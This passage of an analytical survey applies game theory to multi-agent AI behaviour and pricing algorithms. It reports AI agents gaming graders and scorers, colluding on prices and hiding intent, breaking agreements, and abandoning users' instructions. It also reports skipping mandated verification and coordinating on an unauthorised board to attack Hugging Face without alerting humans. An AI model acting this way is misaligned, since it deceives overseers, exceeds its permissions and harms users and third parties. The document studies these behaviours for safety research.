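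The agents' interests still conflicted after they understood each other. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The tournament ended the fight much as a coordinator would in a game of chicken, but it required the agents to bargain over the measure, which they did without involving their users.

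Two further conditions would separate the explanations. In the first, the agents would know from the start that the others had conflicting instructions, so if they still fought, mistaken beliefs could not be the main cause. In the second, all three would have the same target language but still not know about each other, so any fighting could not be mainly due to opposed goals.

Another of Anthropic's experiments gave agents a common goal. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code repository. In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, but these often conflicted, and few made it into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All the games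 were bad. Anthropic describes abandoned work in this experiment but no sabotage, which suggests that opposed goals contributed to the fight over the backend. But these agents knew about each other from the start, which could also explain the difference.

Agents coordinate more easily when they don't rely on each other's work. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview as the model, the forum agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The forum agents also processed about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the directories that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the cost per flaw was similar. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the forum mainly changed where the agents looked.

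### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic also placed three to eight sellers in a Bertrand market, where sellers compete on price. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

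Repeated play can sustain high prices if the sellers are patient enough, but they could also all charge 10. Their prices would match in either case, so equal prices are a sign of collusion only if they are well above cost. Anthropic calls the outcome collusion but doesn't publish the prices.

Even equal prices above cost could result from imitation. Copies of one model that read the same list may simply choose the same number. In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the project the same name. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) study two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model, whose internal bias can affect both prices.

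An experimenter could test this by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. Sellers that punish cheating would lower their prices and keep them low for a while, even after the first seller raised its price again. Sellers that only imitate would follow the price down and straight back up. The experimenter could also end the market after each round with 20% probability, which makes the discount factor δ at most 0.8. When every price is public, the threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so only the group of three could sustain a high price. Imitation, however, should continue in both groups.

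The evidence supports both explanations. The agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) saw all prices from the last 100 periods and wrote down plans for the next one. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), two GPT-4 sellers soon charged high prices without communicating, and they expressed concern about price wars in their plans. This fits a pact enforced by punishment. But harmless-looking changes to the prompt affected how much the agents colluded.

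Cahyono (2026) could not use a two-seller pilot in *Sticky Collusion* because new agents had no competitive behaviour to return to. If agents already avoid competing when they enter a market, a pact formed there cannot explain it. However, Cahyono cites a study in which adding sellers reduced collusion, though not steadily. The thresholds predict such a fall, but imitation alone does not explain it.

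Sellers can reach high prices without exchanging messages, and messages can raise prices further. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers traded with five buyers for 30 rounds, and the sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. Groups of different models didn't always collude less than copies of one model, so similarity between models can't fully explain the collusion.

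### Agreements that someone breaks

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the agents can email each other, trade and send money. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had information that their rivals were AI systems, but not which ones.

All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. If customers always chose the cheapest machine, undercutting them would raise Sol's profit per customer at the location from about 22 cents, its share of a three-way split, to 64 cents. Sol had also promised that everyone would sell out within a couple of days at the agreed price. If that was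 true, undercutting mainly helped Sol sell the same stock sooner.

Sol's proposal was cheap talk. A seller that plans to undercut has at least as much reason to propose a minimum price as one that plans to respect it, so the proposal should not have reassured the others. They could have undercut Sol in turn, but this works only when a seller notices the breach. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week, during which both rivals undercut it.

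| Agent | Agreements broken | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | about $3,200 |

These results come from one round, so they can't show whether breaking agreements is profitable. Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 in the single-player version of the test, which suggests that the agreements did not protect the sellers very well from competition.

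Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an earlier round against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

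According to a summary by NeuronFeed, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Someone who checked only the messages would have concluded that it was competing. *Colosseum* (2026) argues that auditors need evidence of collusive action, since agents may discuss collusion without carrying it out. The Fable 5 case shows the opposite problem, since an agent can also refuse an agreement and still charge the price the agreement would have set.

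### A queue that everyone floods

In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

This is a commons problem, in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource and the cost falls on everyone. Suppose ten agents compete for places worth 100 in total, and each gets a share of the places equal to its share of the requests. If an agent sends *x* requests at a cost of *c* each, and the others together send *S*, its payoff is

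100*x*/(*x* + *S*) − *cx*.

The agent does best when one more request would gain what it costs, which means 100*S*/(*x* + *S*)² = *c*. If all ten agents send the same number, *S* is 9*x*, so *x* = 9/*c*. At a cost of 0.01 per request, they send 9,000 requests in total. At 0.0001, they send 900,000. In both cases, they spend 90 in total to compete for places worth 100.

Agents therefore send more requests when each one is cheaper, but the total waste does not fall. An enforced limit on requests per agent would leave each agent's share unchanged and avoid most of the cost. A fee would not reduce what the agents spend, but the money would go to whoever runs the queue.

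In the model, the flood doesn't reduce the number of places, which may be too optimistic for a real system. Anthropic doesn't state how many jobs the queue could have accepted, so readers can't tell from the figure of 117 how much work the flood prevented.

The agents' similarity probably made the flood worse, since agents running on the same model are likely to discover the same trick. Copies that treated their own choices as evidence of what the others would do might have held back, but these agents didn't. Agents can behave alike without taking their similarity into account when they choose. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, too, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

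Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for the queue. But in the model, an agent still gains by sending more requests than agreed, so the forum would also need a way to detect and punish violations.

### Whether to believe another agent

Anthropic tested whether agents notice lies by having a listener make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. If two scouts disagree, either could be lying. But if one of them also contradicts a third scout, and there is only one liar, the listener can tell that the scout who contradicted both others is lying.

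As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The test measures how well a listener can find an unreliable source, but it isn't a full signalling game, because the scouts had nothing to gain. A liar with its own interests might be harder to detect, because it could tell the truth about minor matters and lie only about the most important decision.

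A second test required the opposite skill. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents had private facts that favoured the right one. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose the right option.

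Agents that voted by tossing coins would have chosen the right option 31% of the time, since a majority of four requires at least three votes. Most models did about as badly as chance, or worse. The agents had no reason to mislead each other, so conflicting interests can't explain the poor results. Anthropic compares them to a pattern in human groups, where people may not mention what only they know, or may not insist on it once the others seem to agree.

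An agent that trusted other agents more would do better in the second test and worse in the first. To do well in both, an agent needs to distinguish a source that contradicts the evidence from one that adds to it. Agents could do this in the first test because the scouts' reports overlapped, but in the second, nobody else could confirm a private fact.

### Agents that stop checking each other

Agents can also come to trust each other when the rules forbid it. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), whose design is described in a report by the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*. Two agents worked through ten tasks each and checked each other's answers. They could accept an answer only after receiving the complete log of the work. But logs averaged 5,289 characters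 and an agent could send at most 1,000 per task, so under the rules they had to reject every answer. The pair still earned points for accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Across ten models, pairs accepted each other's work without the log at least once in about 94% of runs, and did so in 66% of all rounds. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the expected scores. A correct verdict is worth 10 points, and the agents' answers were correct 87% of the time, so accepting without checking earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3.

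The agents had no conflict of interest with each other, although Shi and colleagues call this collusion. Each agent did better by accepting, whatever its partner did, so neither needed a promise or a threat. Their conflict was with the person who wrote the rule and wanted someone to check the work. How the pairs began to break the rule fits this reading. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs negotiated openly in 90% of cases, whereas in 68% of Claude Opus 4.6's cases both agents relaxed the rule without discussing it.

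Points alone don't explain the collusion. When the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of accurate verdicts, collusion among Gemini pairs fell from 72% to zero, even though accepting now earned points more reliably. Rzeczpospolita concludes that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving the higher goal of judging the work correctly.

Cahyono tested whether agents that had colluded would keep doing so when their incentives changed. He saved the histories of 15 colluding pairs for each of three models and continued each history under different conditions, using a similar task with an even shorter message limit. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

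| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a partner is right 87% of the time, the penalty reduces the average payoff from accepting to −1.3, while rejecting still earns 1.3. A player that maximised its points would switch to rejecting as soon as it understood the penalty. Most of these agents kept accepting, so the payoffs predict how the behaviour began better than how it continued. Cahyono chose only pairs that had started to collude within ten rounds, which may exaggerate how persistent the habit is.

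After he ended the rewards and replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the fresh copy rejected every time, while the old agent still accepted in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Two copies of one model can therefore act as different types because they remember different things. The habit of accepting disappeared once the agents could send complete logs, and they then accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty answers.

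Training can also change how an agent responds to the same points. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a separate reward that penalised accepting an answer without the log, even when the answer was correct. Collusion on new task sequences fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of rounds, although the agents still got the old feedback during play. An observer who used that feedback as the agents' payoffs would have predicted the wrong action almost every time.

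### Cheats and whistleblowers

In a larger experiment, agents with the same model and core instructions responded differently to the same temptation. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that were given 71 mathematical problems. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. tbreak reports that they also had randomly assigned mathematical personas. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit.

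The swarm solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader that let false proofs pass. The system added each accepted proof to the library, where other agents learned the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted answers to the remaining 34 problems. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 472* that 9% of the agents cheated readily, 5% refused at first but later joined in, 24% refused and protested or reported the cheating, and 62% never noticed.

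The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted answer. This rule created a race in which an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to a false one. As in the flooded queue, restraint left more for the others.

The warning also lost credibility. One of the agents that changed sides wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that someone enforces the rule and would have an 80% chance of catching each cheat. After seeing three cheats go unpunished, it should be only about 7% sure. A rule that nobody enforces can therefore lose its effect quickly when everyone can see the violations.

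Incentives explain the protesters less well. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 protested, although reporting others took effort and brought no reward. A player that cared only about its own score would have left the reporting to someone else. Some protesters warned other agents, and some stopped working. Their formal complaints had no effect during the run, because nobody was reading them and the agents could not remove false proofs or punish cheats.

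The Next Web reports that the behaviour also appeared in other runs. But one protester guessed that the problems were a test of whether agents would cheat, so some of the agents may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching. Researchers could check this by comparing swarms that have reason to suspect a test with swarms that don't.

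## Reports on systems in use

The best measurements of AI systems outside designed experiments are of pricing software, because researchers can compare many businesses that use it with businesses that don't. Evidence about agents that negotiate for people, or that work together against their instructions, comes from far fewer cases.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used these records from 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. The software adjusts prices using data on sales, costs and competitors. Its developers claim that most customers let it change prices without human intervention.

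No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden shifts in three pricing habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if its clearest shifts in at least two of these habits came within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of those appeared to adopt the software in mid-2017.

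Stations that buy software may have better managers or face different local conditions than those that don't. To separate the software's effect from these differences, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of head-office support. Such support should make a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own circumstances.

By this method, adoption raised the average margin, the gap between retail and wholesale price, by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. Stations without a competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, and prices rose by 4 cents per litre.

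The estimates have changed between versions. Assad's 2020 working paper estimated the rise in two-station markets at 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version that uses responses to oil prices and local weather instead of the size of price changes.

| Version | Share of stations classed as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise where all stations adopted |
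|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 9%, only where stations had competitors | 28% |
| 2021 | about 30% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | about 20% | about 15% | almost 40% |

The first two figures in the last column are for markets with two stations, and the third is for markets with two or three, so the size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. In small markets, margins rise only if every station adopts. The pattern is the same in the version that Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published.

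### Why one adopter is not enough

A simple example shows why both stations may need the software. Suppose two stations each earn €40 an hour at a high price. A station that cuts its price slightly earns €60 an hour until the other matches it, and then both earn €35 an hour for the rest of a 12-hour day. The next morning, both return to the high price. Keeping the high price all day earns a station €480. If the other station takes *k* hours to respond, undercutting it earns

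60*k* + 35(12 − *k*) = 420 + 25*k*.

This is €545 if the response takes five hours but only €445 if it takes one. A station with fast software gains by undercutting a slow rival, but if both respond within an hour, neither gains by undercutting. In a market with two fast stations and one slow one, the fast stations could still take customers from the slow one.

The stations' behaviour fits this account. Assad and colleagues found that after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each was more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often.

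However, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, whereas in the example a fast response deters undercutting as soon as the other station expects it. Assad and colleagues think the programs took that long to learn that undercutting doesn't pay, and they cite simulations in which learning programs also took a long time to settle on high prices. Alternatively, the stations' managers may have learned this from their daily sales and adjusted the software.

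### Other explanations for the higher margins

Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, as they should have if the software raised margins simply by predicting demand or wholesale costs better.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even if the firms are competing. In the German results, margins did not rise where only one of the two stations adopted the software. This counts against the explanation that one station's faster responses are enough to raise prices, but not against one in which both stations need the software.

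A shared supplier is harder to rule out. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. If two competitors use the same program, the supplier may in effect be setting both prices, and a model with two independent players no longer fits. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that programs from different suppliers can also produce correlated prices if they share training data or pre-trained models, much as copies of the same AI system make similar choices. Correlation alone doesn't explain why the stations followed price cuts but not increases, though a common supplier could have written that rule into its program.

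Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they can't observe which software each station used, and recommend that competition authorities carry out a census. If margins rose only where both stations had the same supplier, the supplier would be the likely cause. If margins rose just as much where the suppliers were different, the programs would be more likely to have learned to respond to each other.

The way the researchers identified adopters could also exaggerate the effect. They treated a faster response to rivals as one sign of adoption, but faster responses also sustain high prices in the example. Some pairs of "adopters" may therefore be managers who had started to watch each other closely. Using the brand's adoption rate reduces this problem, but would not remove it if head offices gave their stations other pricing advice at the same time.

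Claims about other industries are much less certain. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) lists allegations of algorithmic collusion in housing, hotels, health insurance, potatoes, pork and poultry. RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents. When asked what part the software had played in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville, a RealPage executive answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." This is cheap talk to potential customers, since landlords will pay more for software that raises rents. It also isn't based on a comparison with similar landlords who don't use the software. According to Clark and Ershov, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, but these don't measure the software's effect on rents either.

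### Agents that traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a field experiment in which language-model agents negotiated sales of real belongings on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the employees they represented.

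Anthropic ran the market four times with the same employees. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which run this was only after answering a survey about all four.

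This was a non-zero-sum game with private information, in which both sides could gain from a deal but wanted different prices. People represented by Opus did better:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
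| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |

The average price was about $20, so Opus improved its owner's price by 12–13%. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

Opus's extra deals may have come partly at other people's expense. The four runs produced 782 deals, so the three runs other than the real one averaged 199. Unless the second all-Opus run produced unusually many deals, the weaker agents did not reduce trade by much, and Opus probably won some deals that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made.

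The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by both models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. This makes sense if people see only their own deals and can't tell what a better negotiator would have got. Someone whose broken folding bike sold for $38 would not know that in another run Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

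Phelps's claim that a more capable player need not win was about games in which a player can visibly commit itself to a move. The agents in Project Deal had no way to do that. Some employees told their agents to negotiate aggressively, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold, or on how much they earned after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either. These instructions were not commitments in the sense used in the chicken game, because the other side couldn't see them and the agents could still give way.

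The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and all the agents were Claude models. The advantage might be larger between strangers, or smaller if owners could approve each deal. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a purchase he could have prevented with a single message.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed the agents' interaction, since OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and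 Greenblatt, 2026).

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and most of the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

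The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 joined because another agent had assigned them work or because the work was being divided among agents, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

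Some agents also ran experiments that could end their own runs but would give the others useful information. Some recruited volunteers with little of their computing budget left. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had nothing to lose and could help hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have eventually run the experiment.

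### Shared interests, conflict or imitation

The agents' interests overlapped heavily. A trick that fooled the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, and one agent using it would not make it less useful to the others. Agents could have read the board without contributing, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of such free-riding. Posting a finding takes very little effort, so even a slight concern for the others could explain most of the sharing.

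Many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, so their sacrifices required less concern for others than they seem to. Suppose an agent that runs an experiment gives up its own chance of passing but raises the chance of each of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points, which amounts to 0.3 extra passes on average. An agent with a 2% chance of passing should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than one fifteenth of its own, while an agent with a 50% chance should do so only if it values another's pass at more than 1.67 times its own.

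The agents' written reasoning often fits this calculation. One agent that still had a very large budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another had proposed a risky experiment but cancelled its own attempt because it thought its existing answer was over 90% likely to pass. These cases suggest that the agents gave some weight to the group, but not that they valued it above their own success.

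The agents were also in conflict with OpenAI, which wanted an honest measure of their abilities. They rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people, and instead thought of their opponent as an automatic scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, no such scorer was in use, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. In the terms of hypergame theory, the attack made sense only in the game the agents thought they were playing, and it gained them nothing in the real one.

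Imitation also played a part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, most quickly. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Following others can still serve an agent's goals if the others seem to know more. An agent that imitates for this reason should stop when the results are poor, whereas one that merely copies others would continue. One of the main coordinators did lose interest after the agents it assigned to the attack failed to find what it was looking for.

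A common-interest game based on the agents' mistaken beliefs therefore explains most of what happened, but it doesn't explain why agents cared about the group or why some accepted orders from strangers. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (November 2026), which draws on METR's cases, Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three hypotheses. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they gave in to pressure, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or developers may have rewarded them for achieving goals as a group.

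Agreeableness can't be the whole explanation, because some agents helped at their own risk without any sign of pressure. To test the third hypothesis, a developer could train two versions of a model, one with group rewards and one without, and give both the same chance to help others to their own detriment.

A few agents refused to go along. One decided not to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. But none tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it.

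GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis behind these findings. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made them seem more considerate or better coordinated than they were.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reading

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from this and similar incidents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). He published them on the same day as METR's findings, while outside investigations continued, and he calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative.

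Anderson's first lesson is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member would be safe alone. The message board gave the agents new abilities and the excuse that others were already attacking. But he thinks it is unclear how strongly bad behaviour spread, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Measuring the spread would require showing the same board to agents that were not trying to cheat.

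The second lesson is that copies of a model can misbehave together when they are in the same situation, even if the model has no hidden long-term goal. Anderson therefore recommends using models from a different family to monitor agents. METR found that nearly all the attackers were instances of one model, which supports his concern. But this doesn't show that a mixed group would have behaved better, since GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

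The third is that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to stop them. Anderson calls the evidence from the incident mixed. The agents looked for help when they were stuck, as he would expect, but they never aimed at more than passing their test. He considers the idea that a group's goals become more ambitious over time even more speculative.

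Training against one problem can cause another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, was an important reason they came to defer to each other. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions could instead encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, and competitive training could encourage conflict.

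Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test with competing vending machines, after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, though perhaps not everywhere, since the model still formed cartels in some of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

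### The encounters nobody reports

Incidents become public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents come into conflict or collude. Suppose 10,000 groups of agents share computers, 1% cause harm, and companies publish half of the harmful cases but only one in a thousand of the others. Companies would then publish 50 harmful cases and about 10 harmless ones, so about five sixths of the published cases would involve harm.

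Cooperation is especially likely to go unreported when it harms nobody or when the people it harms don't notice. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May 2026, but the security investigation began only in July, after their heavy traffic caused an outage. A smaller or more careful group of agents might have gone unnoticed.

The study of German petrol stations largely avoids this problem because the law requires stations to report all their prices, including those that nobody complains about. The researchers still had to infer which stations used the software and why margins rose. Companies that run many agents could create a similar record by keeping logs of a random sample of encounters, along with each agent's instructions, its model and what it knew about the other agents.
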